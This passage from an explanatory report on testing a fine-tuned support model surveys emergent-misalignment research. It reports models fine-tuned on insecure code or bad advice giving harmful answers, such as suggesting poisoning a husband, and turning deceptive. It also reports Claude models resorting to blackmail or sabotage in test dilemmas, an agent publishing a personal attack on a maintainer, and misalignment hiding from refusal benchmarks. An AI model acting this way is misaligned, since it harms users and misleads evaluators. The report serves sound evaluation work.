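A model can also become harmful in ways that the suite doesn't test. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered it by accident in early 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The data didn't label the code as insecure. When a user complained about her husband,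 the model suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

The harmful content of the answers seems to matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in the original study, neither secure code nor insecure code that the user requested for teaching had this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from machine-written bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not from correct advice on the same subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

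### Small models are vulnerable too

Fine-tuning on insecure code has little effect on most small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on it and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on their benchmark. Some of that is to be expected, because the benchmark also includes questions about harm and safety.

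In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a model about the size of the company's, each on bad advice in one subject. They then asked each copy 168 questions from outside its training subject. The copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

The format of the data may explain why advice does more damage than code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment. Support dialogues use the advice format, so bad advice in them could do more damage than the same number of errors in a coding dataset.

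The newest and broadest results come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after it, they report

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This is the share of the possible increase that happened. For example, if a model was deceptive in 50% of its answers before training, a shift of 0.583 would raise that to 79%. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over the datasets. The last two columns are in percentage points.

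| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in refusal rate | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship with model size. They trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also left incoherent answers out of the rates, and coherence fell sharply in some models, for example by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B.

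### Which ordinary benchmarks would have caught it

The model trained on insecure code refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with several benchmarks, and their results show that such a refusal can be misleading.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Parent | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
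| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test | Honesty | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Machiavelli | Behaving ethically when it costs reward | 84.6% | 80.8% | 66.9% |
| The researchers' own test | Completing neutral sentences harmlessly | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |

A team that ran only StrongREJECT would have seen a drop of about 1 point and passed the model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) also got no strong signal from StrongREJECT on a misaligned 14-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to emergent misalignment mostly affecting answers to harmless questions.

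The harmful requests in the company's plan would therefore probably miss it. MMLU-Pro would probably miss it too, since six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability scores. The company is most likely to catch it by running the guard on answers to harmless requests. TruthfulQA would be easy to add but isn't enough alone, because only 7 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 medical models got worse on it.

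The eight questions that most studies use to test for emergent misalignment can miss it. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on one set of wrong maths answers scored zero for misalignment on these questions, despite a shift of 0.31 in deception.

The distance between the test questions and the training data also matters. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can fit harmful data better by becoming generally misaligned than by misbehaving on one subject only. That helps explain why the behaviour spreads, but it spreads unevenly. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 prompts lay from the training data in the parent model's internal states. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm.

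In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

Further training on harmless examples can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment on their test with 200 such examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still got misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data. The company should therefore ask the model some open-ended questions inside a support conversation, with the product's real system prompt.

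### Harmless synthetic data is a different case

The company's dialogues are harmless, so these results don't predict that its model will become misaligned. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the shifts were close to zero. The more likely problem is that harmless training weakens refusals of harmful requests, as Cao and colleagues found. In emergent misalignment, refusals can stay strong while answers to harmless questions become harmful, so a suite needs to test both refusals and answers to harmless questions.

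Tests for misalignment can also give false alarms on harmless data. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on several ordinary datasets, including customer-support conversations. The usual scoring method found misalignment, but many of the answers it counted had only copied the style of the training data, for example by replying to a serious question with fiction. The customer-support model told one user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. Hao and Andrews attribute this to lost knowledge, but a company should still count it as a serious regression because a user who followed the advice could die.

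Data can pass screening and still misalign a model, so checking the dialogues doesn't replace testing the model trained on them.

### "Everything we didn't test is fine too"

Passing a test of one ability is evidence about an untested ability only if the two tend to decline together, and often they don't. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, 15 training runs damaged either truthfulness or alignment, but only 5 damaged both.

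A passed check is even weaker evidence if the team has trained the model on examples like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of this. Its test puts one of Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail or sabotage. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, and its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. Training on answers with better ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and using more of these answers lowered it to about 1%. Yet separate automated audits, which covered other situations, didn't show a reduction in misbehaviour.

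A simple way to see how this can happen is to split the change in a test score into two parts:

$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta T$$

Here $Q$ is the general quality the test is meant to measure, and $T$ is whatever helps only on items like those in the test. Training on similar items can raise $T$ while leaving $Q$ unchanged. An audit that uses different situations also depends on $Q$ but not on $T$, so it can distinguish a gain in $Q$ from a gain in $T$ alone.

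Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a dataset about 28 times smaller, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them. The model trained on it also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. This dataset looked much less like the test, so its effect was more likely to come from $Q$.

Training on test-like examples sometimes generalises. In another project, AI agents developed training methods that improved a model's scores on safety benchmarks, and Anthropic reports that the best method also made the model safer in a separate audit with longer conversations. A company can't know in advance whether a repair will generalise, so it should also test the repair on a different benchmark, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did.

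### "The next model will pass as well"

A passed check doesn't guarantee that another model trained with the same recipe would pass, which matters if the company wants to retrain every month without repeating the check. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study of insecure code, three models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. For this reason, *Open problems in emergent misalignment* recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup.

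A few successful runs say little about how often a recipe fails. If $n$ independent runs all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model passes all three runs of a check, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring that limit down to 5%. Next month's dialogues will also be different, so the company should test each new model.

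### "Attackers won't get through"

A benchmark gives the average result over a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can learn from those that fail. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why a low flagged rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying.

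Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early often prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts. But when they used adversarial prompts, one of the early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. To learn how well the support model resists adversarial prompts, the company would have to let people or another model attack it and change their approach as they go.

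### "It will also work as an agent"

A chat benchmark usually scores one answer at a time. An agent takes many steps, often using tools, and its mistakes can accumulate. If it had an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, about 40% of 50-step tasks would contain at least one.

Agents also meet situations that chat training doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in their tests. The models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, which had been enough for earlier models that people mostly used for chat. Anthropic (2026) describes a real case in which a different agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

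If the company later lets its support model issue refunds or change orders, it will need tests in which the model carries out these actions over a whole conversation.

### Why a limited check is still worth running

The check is still useful despite these limits, because many of the failures in earlier sections were large and some were common. A check with 1,400 prompts would almost certainly detect the 12.7-point rise in flagged Korean answers that Nikkumbh and colleagues found, or a nutrition model that replies in English to nearly everyone. Finding such a problem before release costs a few thousand dollars the first time and much less after that.

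A failed check can be more informative than a pass, because a single confirmed regression shows that the model got worse at something, while a pass can't rule that out. The failed answers also help the team find out why. The team should check the confidence interval first, though, since a good model can fail when there are too few questions.

### Two ways to announce the same results

Suppose the final test gives the results below, which are invented. An overclaiming release statement might read:

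> Our assistant is safe in English and Korean. Extensive benchmarking confirms that fine-tuning caused no loss of quality, and our training method preserves safety.

An exact one might read:

> We compared this model with its parent on the tests listed below, using the system prompt and 16-bit weights that customers get. Every result met the limit we set beforehand. On 1,400 harmful requests in Korean, our guard model flagged 10.0% of the parent's answers and 10.9% of this model's (90% interval for the change: −0.5 to +2.2 points; limit: 3 points). One of the two copies we trained with other seeds failed this test, as did an earlier version of this model. We did not test other languages, attackers who adapt their prompts, or tool use.

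The first statement describes the model as safe, although the guard flagged about one in nine of its Korean answers to harmful requests. It reports no loss, although the data are consistent with a 2.2-point rise in flagged answers. It also attributes the result to a training method that failed with another seed.

Kutasov and colleagues say that their best result, Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests, is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". Anthropic also warns in *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that the new training methods may have damaged abilities it didn't measure.

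For others to judge the check, the report should disclose:

- the exact versions of both models, including any compression
- the size, languages and source of the training data, and any overlap with the tests
- the number of training runs and how the team chose the one it released
- every benchmark it ran, with its version, language and number of items, including any it later dropped
- the system prompt, chat template, decoding settings and answer length limit
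- the guard or judge, its instructions and cut-off scores, and how often it agreed with human readers in each language
- the margins and the date when the team fixed them
- both models' scores on each part, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and the intervals
- earlier versions that failed, and whether the team reused any test items after seeing those failures
- the languages, uses and kinds of attack that it didn't test
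- the individual answers, where privacy and safety allow, so that others can score them again
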